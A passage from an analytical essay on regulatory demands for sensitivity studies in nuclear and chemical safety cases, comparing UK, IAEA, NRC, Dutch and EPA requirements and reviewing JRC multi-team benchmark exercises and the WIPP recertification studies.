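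An operator that submits no sensitivity studies breaks no rule about them, but it risks breaching its licence, which requires an adequate safety case, if the inspector decides that the case is inadequate without them. This gives inspectors real power, but two inspectors could reasonably demand different things. HSE wrote in 1992 that there cannot be "a rigid interpretation of the principles".

Inspectors also read selectively. Under the 2014 edition, how much of a safety case they examine depends on the hazard, recent events at the plant and how much ONR trusts the operator's process for producing safety cases. A trusted operator could therefore run poor sensitivity studies without anyone at ONR looking at them.

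### International and American requirements

The International Atomic Energy Agency uses firmer language. Its *Safety Assessment for Facilities and Activities* (2016) requires operators to carry out both uncertainty and sensitivity analysis and to take account of them in the results and conclusions. The agency asks operators to describe each uncertainty by its source, nature and degree, then analyse those that could affect a decision, including major assumptions about parameters, scenarios and models.

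Scenarios are a useful addition to the British list of assumptions, data and methods because they prompt the operator to consider accidents that the base case leaves out. But the agency does not inspect British power stations, and its requirements take effect in Britain only through national law and regulators. The 2006 edition explained that Britain's goal-setting law does not apply the agency's requirements prescriptively, although the principles reflect them. What the agency states with "shall" therefore appears in ONR's principles with "should".

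The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is more precise, partly because its guidance deals with a narrower question. Regulatory Guide 1.174 (2018) applies when a reactor's owner uses a risk estimate to support a request to change something in the basis of its licence, such as how often it tests a pump. The owner must report, among other results, the change in core damage frequency, which is how often the reactor fuel would suffer serious damage.

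The NRC treats an increase in core damage frequency of less than 1 in 1,000,000 a year as very small. For an increase between 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 100,000 a year, the owner also has to show that the plant's total frequency is below about 1 in 10,000 a year. The NRC does not normally consider larger increases. The limits for large early releases of radioactive material are similar but ten times stricter.

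Under the guide, a change should generally stay in the same region when the owner runs sensitivity studies with reasonable alternative assumptions. Suppose less frequent pump tests raise the core damage frequency by 0.8 in 1,000,000 a year in the base case, but by 3 in 1,000,000 under another reasonable assumption about how pumps deteriorate. The second result falls outside the "very small" region. It does not decide the request by itself, but the owner can expect to answer questions about the plant's total risk.

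A companion report, NUREG-1855 (2017), explains which assumptions need this treatment. An assumption is "key" if a reasonable alternative could change the comparison with the limits. An alternative is reasonable if it has broad acceptance among specialists and a technical basis at least as sound as that of the assumption it would replace. This standard stops critics from demanding endless reruns with far-fetched models. It also lets the operator exclude an unwelcome alternative, since a new hypothesis seldom has broad acceptance, even when it later turns out to be right.

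NUREG-1855 also deals with a mistake that is easy to make when inputs vary together. Two pumps of the same type share one uncertain failure rate, so if one is worse than expected, the other is too. Suppose the probability of failure is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.03. An analyst who squares the average gets 0.02², or 0.0004, for both pumps failing. The right answer is the average of 0.01² and 0.03², which is 0.0005, a quarter higher. American analysts call this shared uncertainty the state-of-knowledge correlation. It exists even if the pumps fail independently, because the analyst doesn't know the rate.

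If the result of a rerun crosses a limit, the owner can improve the model, narrow the request, add a compensating safety measure or monitor the equipment after the change. These options make the NRC's approach more useful than just telling owners to do sensitivity studies. The NRC's guidance is not binding either, and an owner may propose another method.

### Chemical works, offshore platforms and rockets

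British law on chemical and offshore safety requires operators to assess the risk of major accidents but does not dictate the calculation. Under HSE's *Guidance on Risk Assessment for Offshore Installations* (2006), the depth of the assessment can rise with the installation's risk and complexity. A simple installation may need only a qualitative assessment, in which experienced people place each accident in a category such as "unlikely" or "severe", while a complex one may need a full quantitative risk assessment.

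A requirement for sensitivity studies has to work for both qualitative and quantitative assessments. The operator of a simple platform has no failure rate to double, but it can move an accident of uncertain likelihood from "unlikely" to "possible" and check whether the risk becomes unacceptable. If it does, the assessment depends on a judgement that someone should examine. A rule written only for numerical models would miss such judgements and might encourage operators to avoid numbers.

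Launch operators face a harder problem with data, because a new rocket has almost no flight record. Under the Space Industry Regulations 2021, they too must produce a safety case, and the law behind the regulations allows a licence only if the risks to the public are acceptable and as low as reasonably practicable. Even if a rocket's first two launches succeed, a failure rate as high as 78 per cent is still consistent with the record at the 95 per cent confidence level. Nobody would use that figure, but the operator has to base any lower one on tests, similar rockets and judgement. HSE's old instruction to concentrate on inputs that lack statistics would suit this industry well.

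### Prescribing the model and the data

A regulator can avoid many of these difficulties by making the choices itself. For many hazardous chemical sites, the Netherlands prescribes the software, Safeti-NL, and a manual that sets out which accidents to include and how often to assume they happen. The *Reference Manual Bevi Risk Assessments* (2009) assumes that a pressurised storage tank suddenly loses its whole contents once in 2,000,000 years. The operator supplies facts about the site, such as the substances, their quantities and the location of the tanks. Dutch planning rules limit the calculated risk to 1 in 1,000,000 a year for homes and other vulnerable buildings.

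The case for this approach is good. The calculation decides where people may build houses, and two neighbours should not get different answers because two factories hired different consultants. An operator cannot improve its result by choosing a favourable failure rate. An official who doubts the result can check it by entering the same data into the same program, which is much easier than judging a model built for a single plant. The government can also study the sensitivity of the method once, more carefully than a small company could, instead of asking hundreds of operators to do it separately.

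The weakness of a prescribed value is that it can be wrong for everyone at once. Suppose a regulator told every owner of a valve plant to assume that 5 per cent of valve failures are shared. The calculation for a plant with the original valves would give 5.9 accidents per 100,000 years, and the plant would pass. If the true share were 10 per cent, the real figure would be 10.8, and every such plant would be above the limit even though its owner had done the calculation correctly. An operator's result would also not reflect unusually good or bad maintenance.

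Prescribing values works best where there are many similar plants, a long accident record and a need to treat people equally. It works poorly for a new type of reactor, because the regulator knows less about it than the designer does. Even when values are prescribed, somebody has to test them and publish how changing them affects the result.

British nuclear regulation has also included some prescriptive rules. In 1992, HSE said that operators could not normally claim that a safety system built from identical components would fail less than once in 100,000 demands, whatever their calculations showed. Two identical pumps that each fail once in 1,000 starts would fail together once in a million if they were independent, so the rule raised the assumed failure rate tenfold. HSE called the figure a judgement about what the available data could support, and accepted that a strong case might justify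 a lower failure rate.

HSE similarly prescribed assumptions for estimating doses to people off site in design basis accidents. The analyst had to place a person at the point of greatest dose, choose the weather that would make the dose highest and ignore most emergency measures. The operator did not need to study sensitivity to wind direction, because HSE had already fixed the worst case. A goal-setting regulator can prescribe a few of the most disputed inputs and leave the rest to the operator.

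### Seven things a checkable demand has to settle

A demand is checkable if a reviewer can tell whether the operator has met it without guessing what it meant. The differences between these texts suggest seven things that the regulator, or the operator with the regulator's agreement, needs to settle.

1. Which inputs the operator must vary. A power station's model has far too many to list, so a rule has to select them. HSE's 1992 rule picks out unsupported judgements, and the NRC's picks out assumptions that could change the decision. ONR's draft offers a third possibility. It expects operators to understand and justify any class of accident or feature of the plant that contributes about a tenth or more of the total risk, and a regulator could ask for reruns of the assumptions behind each of these. In the valve plant, that rule would immediately select shared failures, which cause two-thirds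 of the accidents.

2. How far each input moves, and who decides. If the operator sets the range after seeing the results, it can stop just short of the break-even value. The regulator can set the range itself, or make the operator justify it from data and write it down before the reruns.

3. Whether inputs change one at a time or together. A demand for "sensitivity studies" does not tell the operator to try combinations, and the valve plant fails only when both inputs change.

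4. Which other models to try. Two computer programs that use the same formula are a check on the programming. They are not a check on the formula, so the demand has to call for a different assumption about how the plant behaves.

5. Which result to report, and against what limit. ONR's draft has one indicator for an individual's risk of death from accidents and another for accidents that kill 100 people or more, which should not happen more than once in 100,000 years. If the population of a town ten kilometres away doubles, the risk to the nearest neighbour stays the same, but an accident that would have killed 60 people may now kill 120. An operator who reported only the individual risk would find no sensitivity at all.

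6. What happens when a rerun crosses the limit. Automatic refusal would be too harsh, since almost any plant fails if the analyst makes enough inputs bad at once. If nothing happens, the operator can file the study and forget it. A workable rule would make the operator respond with better data, a reason to reject the rerun or a change to the plant.

7. Who sees the studies. The 2026 draft expects operators to document their models for review and to write safety cases that allow independent review, but the principle on sensitivity studies does not say that every rerun must be in the case. ONR is more explicit about artificial intelligence. If it has a substantial influence on the content or analysis of a safety case, the operator should make that "transparent to the reader". A similar sentence about sensitivity studies would be short and easy to check.

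The table compares the texts on these points.

| | HSE, 1992 | ONR, 2014 | ONR, 2026 draft | International agency | NRC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inputs | Broad classes, plus judgements without data | Broad classes, plus assumptions about plant and operators | Broad classes, plus any assumption in the risk model | Uncertainties that could affect decisions | Assumptions that could change the comparison with the limits |
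| Ranges | Open | Open | Open, apart from "small" changes for cliff edges | Open | Reasonable alternatives, with a definition |
| Joint changes | Open | Open | Open | Partly, through uncertainty analysis | Partly, including shared failure rates |
| Other models | Yes, if the result is sensitive | Yes, if the result is sensitive | "Methods of calculation" only | Modelling assumptions | Yes |
| Result and limit | Conclusions in general | Conclusions, with advice on numerical targets | Conclusions in general | Conclusions in general | Named results and limits |
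| Crossing the limit | Open | Pessimism about narrow passes | Open | Open | Several options for the owner |
| Who sees the studies | Open | Documentation for reviewers | Documentation for reviewers | Regulator, through the safety report | Regulator, with the request |

The NRC comes closest to a complete demand, but it had the advantage of writing for one kind of plant and one kind of decision. Regulators can ask for more when they write for a single site, as they did in the US rules for the nuclear waste repository in New Mexico. ONR's principles have to cover reactors, fuel factories and waste stores, so they could not sensibly set ranges and limits for every input. But ONR could expect each operator to propose answers to the seven points and agree them with the inspector before the analysis starts.

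For the valve plant, such an agreement would fit in a paragraph. The operator varies the failure probability from 0.01 to 0.02 and the shared fraction from 0.02 to 0.05, and gives reasons for both ranges. It tests each change alone and both together, then repeats the shared-failure runs with a model in which the valves fail more often in freezing weather. It compares every result with the limit of 10 accidents per 100,000 years, responds in writing to any that exceed it, and sends the full set to the regulator.

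An operator who had only the general wording could report three results, all within the limit: 7.8 and 5.9 from two separate changes to the inputs, and 3.0 again from a second computer program. Under the agreement, the same operator would also have to report 13.6 for the two changes together and 12.5 for cold weather with more shared failures. It would then have to explain why those conditions cannot occur or guard against them, for example by heating the valves or giving each its own pipe.

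## Experiments in which several teams analysed the same plant

Even under such an agreement, the operator chooses the model, the failure data and the ranges. Researchers can find out how much those choices matter by having several competent teams analyse the same plant and comparing their answers. The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's research service, has organised such exercises since the 1980s. In one, ASSURANCE, the teams' estimates of how often a particular accident would happen differed by a factor of about 25,000.

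### Seven teams and an ammonia store

ASSURANCE ran from May 1998 to April 2001. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) reports the results. The seven teams included HSE, the Dutch research organisation TNO and the consultancy Det Norske Veritas (DNV). They analysed a real plant that stores ammonia, a toxic gas, for a fertiliser factory. It has a refrigerated tank for 15,000 tonnes, ten pressurised tanks holding up to 100 tonnes each, an import pipeline, and equipment for unloading ships and trucks.

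Every team received the same documents and the same answers to questions, and could join a single site visit. The organisers altered the surroundings and weather data to hide the plant's identity. Each team used its own methods, failure data and software. *EU Advances in identifying sources of uncertainty in risk analyses*, by Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, reports that no two teams identified hazards in exactly the same way, but all found the most serious accidents. The teams then agreed on eleven reference accidents for everyone to analyse.

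Six teams estimated how often each accident would happen. The seventh counted how many independent things would have to go wrong first, without estimating how likely each was. It rated a truck tank rupture among the most likely accidents, while the other six rated it the least likely.

Those six agreed fairly well on the order of the accidents but not on the numbers. The table shows the highest estimate divided by the lowest, before and after the organisers supplied more facts about the plant.

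| Accident | First round | With common plant data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10-inch pipe breaks | 20,000 | 6 |
| 4-inch pipe from a pressurised tank breaks | 6,800 | 44 |
| 20-inch pipe breaks | 100 | 15 |
| Ship's unloading arm fails | 1,400 | 600 |
| Truck's unloading arm fails | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| Pressurised tank ruptures | 26 | about 30 |
| Truck's tank ruptures | 150 | 3,100 |

Much of the first-round disagreement was about facts that a real operator would know. One team counted 10 metres of the import pipeline and another counted 1,000. One assumed that the 10-inch pipe was in use for 8,000 hours a year, and another assumed 20 hours. For the second round, the organisers fixed the pipe lengths, the hours of use and the number of deliveries.

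Lauridsen and colleagues concluded that common data had generally cut the spread to a factor of 10 to 100, except for the truck's unloading arm. Their figures support this for the pipes, but estimates for the ship's unloading arm still differed 600-fold, and estimates for the truck's tank moved further apart because one team raised its figure at least twentyfold.

The truck's unloading arm was harder to assess. One team considered four ways for it to fail: the arm breaks, the truck moves while connected, a flange is defective, or someone connects the flanges badly. Published failure data covered only the first, so the team guessed the frequencies of the other three, and those guesses largely determined its estimate of about one failure in 480 years. The other five estimates ranged from one in 170,000 years to one in 6.7 million. Lauridsen and colleagues call the high estimate exceptionally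 pessimistic, and without it the spread falls to a factor of 40. But trucks can move while connected, and leaving that out does not make an estimate more accurate.

### From the accident to the map

The teams also calculated how far the gas would travel. One measure was the distance at which its concentration falls to 6,200 parts per million, which kills about one in a hundred people exposed for half an hour. Another was the distance at which the yearly risk of death for someone who never leaves the spot falls to a given level.

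| Result | Shortest distance | Longest distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6,200 parts per million, ship's tank ruptures | 65 m | 10,000 m |
| 6,200 parts per million, refrigerated tank ruptures | 250 m | 4,755 m |
| 6,200 parts per million, pressurised tank ruptures | 570 m | 3,800 m |
| Risk of death of 1 in 100,000 a year, all accidents | 125 m | 1,310 m |
| Risk of death of 1 in 1,000,000 a year, all accidents | 820 m | 1,676 m |

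For the ship, the science was unsettled. Some of the spilled ammonia dissolves in the water and the rest evaporates, and the teams' estimates of the share that evaporates ranged from 8 to 60 per cent. For the refrigerated tank, the teams used "catastrophic rupture" to mean different accidents. Some assumed that the tank vanished and released everything at once. Others assumed that the inner steel tank failed but the concrete wall around it held the liquid, and one team assumed that 40 per cent of the roof broke.

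The teams' distances in the last row of the table differ by a factor of two, which means the teams disagree by roughly a factor of ten about the risk at a given house. Averaged over the teams, the risk was 1 in 100,000 a year at 615 metres and 1 in 1,000,000 at 1,179 metres, so going about twice as far out cuts the risk tenfold.

These distances determine where people may build. In a system like the French one, which was based on the consequences of chosen accidents, a planner would set the inner zone around the pressurised tanks at 570 or 3,800 metres, depending on which team did the analysis. Under the Dutch limit for new plants, 1 in 1,000,000 a year, the restricted area would be 2.1 or 8.8 square kilometres. Lauridsen and colleagues found that the choice of team could matter more than the choice between the two countries' approaches.

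Disagreement between teams threatens a safety case only when the acceptance criterion lies within the range of their estimates. The teams also estimated how many people a single accident might harm at a frequency of once in 100,000 years, and their answers ran from 20 to 2,000. Because the organisers had deliberately invented a dense population, every estimate exceeded the Dutch criterion of 10, and every team that did the calculation found the plant unacceptable.

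Lauridsen and colleagues used their judgement to rate the causes of the disagreement from one star to five. Only the definition of the accident got five. The failure frequencies of unloading arms and pressurised tanks got four, as did the choice between models for light, neutral and heavy gas. Differences between dispersion programs and the analyst's caution or judgement each got three, and the flow from a short broken pipe got one. An operator who doubles and halves every failure rate but never questions what "rupture" means has therefore not tested the top-rated cause. Lauridsen and colleagues recommended that operators report their assumptions clearly in the safety report so that the authority can trace them, but acknowledged that a complete list is difficult to produce.

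### Fixing the accident and the software

If differently defined accidents cause so much of the spread, a tighter specification should reduce it, and so should giving every team the same program. *Uncertainties in chemical risk assessment* (Amendola, Contini and Ziomas, 1992) describes an earlier JRC exercise in which 11 teams analysed another ammonia store between 1988 and 1990. Its organisers planned to separate the effect of the team from the effect of the method. Under the plan recorded by CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, one team would run a risk program called SAFETI twice, first quickly with default settings and then with carefully prepared data. The Dutch environment ministry would do the quick run independently. Comparing the two quick runs would isolate the effect of the team, and comparing the first team's quick and careful runs would isolate the effect of the method.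 ASSURANCE, a decade later, gave its teams more freedom, so it could not separate the two effects as cleanly. Lauridsen and colleagues noted, however, that different analysts using the same program had often obtained significantly different results.

Ham, Marangon and colleagues tested the effect of a tighter specification in *Benchmark Exercise on Risk Assessment Methods Applied to a Virtual Hydrogen Refuelling*, in which nine organisations assessed an imaginary hydrogen filling station near flats and a school. In the first stage, the organisations chose which accidents to assess and which methods to use. Two teams sorted accidents on a risk matrix, a grid of likelihood against severity. One put more than 20 accidents in the red zone, and the other put all of its accidents in the green zone, where no further safety measures are necessary. The two teams used different scales for their grids,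 so the colours did not mean the same thing. The assumed chance that escaping hydrogen would not ignite ranged from zero to 85 per cent.

The organisers found these results too different to compare, so they specified four leaks exactly and six organisations calculated the consequences. For an 8-millimetre leak inside the compressor building, estimates of the gas release rate mostly agreed within a factor of two, but the explosion pressures ranged from 0.2 to 12 bar. Buildings not designed to resist explosions collapse at 0.3 bar. DNV, which had the lowest figure, assumed that the wall would give way early and relieve the pressure. GexCon, a Norwegian explosion-safety company, had the highest and assumed strong walls. It also submitted a simpler calculation for the same leak, which gave 0.4 bar. The specification described the leak in detail but let analysts choose the strength of the wall,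 and Ham and colleagues asked that future exercises leave fewer such choices open.

### Comparing predictions with measurements

None of these exercises could show which team was right, because nobody had released the gas. A more recent comparison, *Pressure-Liquefied Ammonia Jet Dispersion* (Gant, Chang and colleagues, 2025), collected 27 sets of predictions from 21 teams for field trials in which experimenters had sprayed ammonia over flat ground and measured the concentration downwind. The larger trials, in Nevada in 1983, released 10 to 41 tonnes each. The smaller ones took place in Sweden in 1993 and 1994.

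All the teams received the same release rate, temperature, wind speed and other inputs, but at any given distance their predictions spanned up to one or two orders of magnitude about the measurements. *Summary of results from the Jack Rabbit III international model inter-comparison exercise* (Gant, Chang and colleagues, 2022) gives examples in a table. In the first Nevada trial, sensors 800 metres away measured 8,790 parts per million. The 19 predictions ranged from 569 to 17,672, and ten of them fell below 6,200, the level that ASSURANCE used for its lethal zone. The release lasted only two minutes, so people there would not have had the half-hour exposure that the 6,200 figure assumes. Still, those ten predictions would have put the 6,200 boundary closer than 800 metres, leaving out a place where the measured concentration was above that level.

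No type of model did best. Most models met the usual acceptance criteria "given appropriate inputs", but teams using the same software chose different inputs. Five groups used the commercial program PHAST, and some of their results differed by a factor of two for the Nevada trials and ten for the Swedish ones. In one Swedish trial, four of the groups predicted 155, 256, 648 and 653 parts per million at the farthest sensors, which measured 70. The results differed mainly because some groups described the start of the jet as vapour alone and others as a mixture of vapour and liquid droplets.

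Some groups also ran their own sensitivity tests. DNV, which develops PHAST, varied the atmospheric stability, humidity, wind speed and averaging time and found only minor differences. Syngenta, a chemical company, found much the same. These tests varied obvious inputs such as the weather, but most of the disagreement came from the treatment of the jet, which the analysts had chosen before they started and which could change the result much more. An operator could still honestly have cited the tests in a safety case as evidence that the result was robust.

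### Ranges narrower than the disagreement

The same problem had appeared in a more general form in the 1980s, when the JRC ran four exercises on the methods behind probabilistic safety assessment. *Insights from the benchmark exercises and impact on methodological development* (Poucet, 1991) lists their subjects as system reliability, failures with a shared cause, human error and sequences of events. In an early exercise on system reliability, teams gave error ranges for their own estimates. Lauridsen and colleagues, citing a 1986 paper by Aniello Amendola of the JRC, report that these ranges were significantly narrower than the spread of estimates between teams.

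Suppose each team gives a best estimate with the same margin on either side. If the estimates spread more widely than a single team's range, at least one range must miss the true value, which is more damaging than ordinary disagreement. If every range contained the true value, each estimate would be within one margin of it, so no two estimates could be more than two margins apart, which is the width of a single range. This conclusion holds even if nobody knows the true value, as long as all the teams are estimating the same thing.

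The valve plant shows how this can happen without dishonesty. Suppose the operator takes a failure probability of 0.01 from a database that gives a range of 0.007 to 0.014. The accident frequency then runs from 1.9 to 4.7 per 100,000 years, comfortably within the limit of 10. The operator has done a proper sensitivity study, but another competent analyst, using a database whose best estimate is 0.03, gets a base-case frequency of 14.6, which exceeds the limit.

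An error range usually covers the scatter within the data and model that the team has chosen. It leaves out the chance that the team should have chosen others, and a team confident in its choice has little reason to include that chance. A regulator who asks an operator for a range and a rerun at each end will therefore tend to see too little uncertainty. The regulator would do better to ask the operator to collect the values that other databases and analysts would use, or to have a second team choose its inputs before it sees the first team's. Lauridsen and colleagues mention the finding in a single sentence without figures, so the finding gives no standard factor for widening a range.

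### How far the evidence goes

Apart from the field trials, these exercises measured how much the teams disagreed, not how wrong they were. Six teams' estimates can differ a thousandfold while one is nearly right, and teams that agree can all be wrong. Several ASSURANCE teams started from a frequency of 1 in 2,000,000 a year for the rupture of a pressurised tank. The Dutch manual prescribes the same figure, so their agreement probably comes more from shared sources than from independent evidence.

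ASSURANCE may exaggerate the spread that a regulator would see in practice, because its teams had less contact with the plant's staff than consultants normally do, and some of them misunderstood the layout. However, none of the teams needed to get a plant approved, and a research exercise cannot measure the pressure an operator's analyst may feel to choose the more favourable of two defensible figures.

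The ASSURANCE results are also limited by their age, because analysts now have better software and more failure data than the teams had in 1998. The ammonia comparison, which ran from 2021 to 2024, suggests that newer programs have not removed the disagreement about how gas spreads, but it did not test accident frequencies or total risk.

Common data and definitions narrow the spread of results when teams disagree because they lack facts, as the 10-inch pipe showed. The JRC has since gone further with *Handbook of Scenarios for Assessing Major Chemical Accident Risks* (Gyenes, Wood and Struckl, 2017), which provides common accident scenarios for six types of dangerous substance. Shared definitions would have prevented the confusion over "catastrophic rupture", but if a definition or any other prescribed value is wrong, every team that uses it will repeat the error.

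### When reviewers start from the same analysis

Regulators might agree more closely because they all start from the operator's analysis. Fabbri, Jirsa and Contini (2007), in *Benchmark Exercise in Quantitative Area Risk Assessment in Central and Eastern European*, tested this with officials and risk experts from countries that had recently joined the EU or were about to. The participants reviewed a modified version of a real risk analysis for a Hungarian plant that unloaded sulphur dioxide from tank wagons and stored ethanol.

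The reviewers' opinions varied at least as much as the results of teams that had done separate analyses. For a leak that required both a flexible pipe and its protection valve to fail, the original analysis gave a frequency of once in 2,000,000 years, while one reviewer estimated once in 2,000 years. The consultant responsible for the original data objected that some of the reviewers' figures were unrealistic and that no existing data source was likely to support them. Fabbri and colleagues partly blamed the authorities' lack of reliable reference databases, which leaves officials with little more than their own opinion to set against the operator's.

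The reviewers spent much of their time on failure frequencies and on the formulas for how many people a given dose would kill. They gave little attention to the assumption that staff would stop a leak within 20 minutes. When the organisers reran the analysis with longer reaction times, the calculated risk rose substantially. It was much more sensitive to the reaction time than to other inputs. The reviewers could also have checked the reaction time without a database, by asking the plant to hold a drill and timing it.

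## A regulator's requests and an operator's answers at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant

Officials who doubt an operator's inputs can test those doubts if they can make the operator rerun the model. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) required such reruns at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, a nuclear waste repository near Carlsbad, New Mexico. It explained its requests and its assessment of the answers in *Criteria for the Certification and Recertification of the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant* (2017).

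The US Department of Energy (DOE) operates the repository. It buries waste from nuclear weapons production, mostly contaminated rags, tools, protective gear and sludge, in a layer of salt 655 metres underground. Salt flows slowly under pressure, so it should eventually close around the waste and seal it in. The first waste arrived in March 1999. Since then DOE has had to apply to EPA periodically, at first every five years, to show that the site still meets the limits on radioactive releases. Sandia National Laboratories does the calculations for DOE.

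### The limits and the release curve

The federal rule 40 CFR 191 limits how much radioactive material may escape from a repository of this kind in 10,000 years. A second rule, 40 CFR 194, interprets those limits for this site and lists what an application must contain. Because nobody can prove what will happen over 10,000 years, DOE has to show only a "reasonable expectation" that the repository will comply.

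The rules measure releases in "EPA units", which are scaled to the amount of waste in the repository when it closes. The probability of a release larger than 1 unit must be at most 0.1, and the probability of a release larger than 10 units must be at most 0.001.

Nearly all the risk comes from future drillers who do not know the repository is there. The 2014 application assumed that they would drill about 67 deep boreholes per square kilometre over the 10,000 years. A drill that goes through the waste brings some of it to the surface, along with material that falls in from the sides of the hole. Rotting waste and corroding steel produce gas, and high enough gas pressure can push loose solids or salty water (brine) containing dissolved plutonium up the hole. Contaminated brine can also seep from the borehole into a higher layer of rock and flow off the site. At the 0.001 point, brine coming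 straight up the borehole matters most, and this release requires both high pressure and enough brine.

Sandia runs the model 300 times, drawing a different set of values for the uncertain inputs each time. Each run gives a curve showing the probability of exceeding each size of release. DOE reports the average of these curves and an upper 95 per cent confidence limit on that average. In the 2014 application, the release with a 0.001 probability of being exceeded was 0.261 units on the average curve, against the limit of 10.

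This is already a thorough uncertainty analysis. EPA and DOE mostly disputed the ranges and assumptions that went into it.

### Why EPA wanted more runs

DOE's calculated releases had risen with every new assessment until 2014, when they fell. At the 0.001 point, the figure dropped from 0.72 units in the 2009 application to 0.261. DOE had assumed stronger waste, changed its treatment of steel corrosion, lowered the probability that a driller would hit pressurised brine below the repository, and corrected some errors. Each change might have been justified, but a regulator has good reason to look closely when an operator makes many changes and the total falls by nearly two-thirds.

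EPA may ask DOE for more information at any time. When it reviewed the 2004 and 2009 applications, EPA asked DOE to redo the whole assessment with EPA's corrections, and the corrected version became the baseline for the next application. This time EPA asked for four sensitivity studies, SEN1 to SEN4, and did not require a new baseline. One reason was that an underground radiation release in February 2014 had forced DOE to plan a new layout, so a full reassessment would have described a repository that DOE was about to change.

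### Three studies of how the salt closes

The first three studies dealt with empty space in the repository. The rooms at its north end are for operations and experiments and hold no waste. In DOE's model, these rooms stayed partly open for the whole 10,000 years, with 18 per cent of their volume empty. EPA expected the salt to close and heal within about 200 years.

*Non-Waste Area Sensitivity Study* (Day and Zeitler, 2016), a Sandia presentation to EPA, describes the disagreement. EPA wanted the empty space to shrink to about 1 per cent, a figure based on a 1987 calculation. Sandia pointed out that the calculation ignored gas trapped in the rooms, which would resist closure. EPA and Sandia did not resolve the disagreement, but they agreed to test whether the difference mattered.

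SEN1 was supposed to simulate the rooms closing in steps, 50 and 200 years after the repository shut, and the damaged rock around them healing after 500 years. The program that calculates brine and gas flow could not handle the sudden changes. Sandia tried two sets of values from EPA and more than ten variations. Many runs never finished, and those that did gave large negative pressures, which are physically impossible.

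Sandia then tried simpler runs. Some kept the rooms either tightly closed or wide open throughout. Others closed them in steps, but with the troublesome part of the flow equations switched off. Total releases hardly changed. EPA agreed to stop SEN1, partly because 200 years is a small part of 10,000, and partly because it thought SEN2 and SEN3, which would treat the rooms as closed from the beginning, would also cover gradual closure.

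That reasoning works if a partly closed room always gives a result between those of an open room and a closed one. In Day and Zeitler's runs for an undisturbed repository, however, slightly more brine flowed into the waste area in DOE's base case, which has partly open rooms, than in either extreme. Other settings also differed, so room closure may not explain the difference, which had no visible effect on total releases.

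In SEN2, gas from the waste could no longer escape into the northern rooms, so the pressure around the waste rose and a borehole would bring up more loose solids. The waste area also held slightly less brine, which roughly offset the effect of the higher pressure on releases of contaminated brine. Day, Camphouse and Zeitler (2016), in *WIPP Performance Assessment*, report that the average release rose by about 4 per cent at the 0.001 point and did not change significantly at 0.1. They add that EPA chose the changed values and that readers should not attribute them to Sandia.

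SEN3 included the same changes and also treated the barriers between waste areas, which are plugs of loose mined salt 100 feet long, as fully healed. The average release at the 0.001 point rose about 15 per cent, from 0.261 to 0.299 units. The upper confidence limit rose only slightly, from 0.384 to 0.387.

The increase was small, but it was contrary to the reasoning behind DOE's original model. According to Day and colleagues, that model kept the northern rooms open because this let more brine reach the waste, which should increase releases. The assumption was conservative about brine but optimistic about pressure, because open rooms also let gas escape, and in SEN3 the effect of pressure was larger.

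The SEN1 runs show that DOE's figure of 18 per cent made little difference in the 2014 design. That is a good reason to stop arguing about the figure for that application, but it is not evidence of whether the rooms will close. The runs therefore do not support Day and Zeitler's conclusion that the figure was "appropriate". EPA accepted DOE's treatment and warned that it would have to reconsider the matter if a new design left more open space.

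### Several disputed inputs at once

SEN4 made no changes to the salt but combined six other changes. Two corrected mistakes. DOE had modelled one barrier at the north end instead of the two in the design, and a program that calculates the release of loose solids contained an error. The other four changed inputs on which EPA and DOE disagreed.

| Input | DOE's 2014 application | SEN4 | EPA's decision |
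| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability that a borehole also hits pressurised brine | Based mainly on drillers' voluntary reports | EPA's estimate, which also uses geophysical surveys | Rejected DOE's method and made its own the future baseline |
| How much plutonium and similar elements dissolve | DOE's selection of experiments | A revised selection, with higher solubility | Let DOE's version stand, but asked for an update |
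| Lowest strength of the waste | 2.22 pascals | 1.6 pascals | Accepted 2.22 for this application, preferred 1.6 in future |
| Corrosion of steel by hydrogen sulphide | Continues | Switched off, as if a coating protected the steel | Accepted DOE's model, but asked for an update |

In SEN4, the average release at the 0.001 point rose from 0.261 to 0.541 units, reversing about three-fifths of the fall since 2009. *WIPP PA Sensitivity Studies in Support of CRA-2014 Completeness Determination*, a 2018 conference paper from Sandia, puts the increase at about 107 per cent, compared with about 15 per cent at the 0.1 point. The average, its upper confidence limit and every individual curve were still below the limits.

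When an analyst changes six inputs at once, it can be hard to tell which one moved the result. EPA partly solved this problem by examining each route to the surface separately. The strength of the waste affects only how much of it washes off the sides of a borehole, and the amount released by that route hardly changed, so EPA could conclude that waste strength did not matter even though it had never changed that input alone. The method works less well for contaminated brine. EPA attributed most of the increase to solubility, the brine pockets and corrosion, but did not state in its decision how much each contributed.

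The strength result also covers only a small change in the lower limit. In 2009, DOE used a lower limit of 0.05 pascals. It raised this to 2.22 after laboratory tests in which flowing water wore away samples of imitation waste. EPA thought that using tests was reasonable, but three of the five tests on weak samples had given scattered results, so it asked DOE to use the lowest result, 1.6, instead of the average. SEN4 tested the change from 2.22 to 1.6, not the much larger one from 0.05 to 2.22, and EPA acknowledged that the effect was small because the change was small.

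EPA was stricter about the brine pockets. The rock below the salt contains pockets of high-pressure brine, and a borehole that passed through the waste into one could bring contaminated brine to the surface. Before 2014, DOE had used a range of probabilities for hitting a pocket, averaging 30.5 per cent and reaching 60 per cent. Its new method gave lower probabilities and left out the geophysical surveys of the site. EPA objected, and added that recent data suggested there might be more brine under the repository than either side had thought.

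EPA rejected DOE's method even though the repository passed easily with EPA's own figures, and I think EPA was right. Passing the test settled the 2017 recertification decision, but it did not make DOE's estimate a sound starting point for the next application, in which other inputs would also change. EPA could reasonably drop the issue of waste strength because it hardly affected the result.

SEN4 was less helpful on plutonium, which can dissolve in two chemical forms, plutonium(III) and the much less soluble plutonium(IV). DOE assumed that each form would dominate in half of its runs, but EPA thought plutonium(III) was more likely to dominate. None of the four studies changed that assumption directly. EPA accepted the assumption for the time being because the repository still passed when SEN4 used higher solubilities for plutonium(III). EPA recommended that independent experts review both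 this question and the modelling of open areas.

EPA's requests specified most of the seven points needed to check whether a demand for sensitivity analysis has been met, including which values to use and which results to report. But no run came close to a limit, so the case cannot show how EPA would have responded to a failure.

### Whether anyone tested everything together

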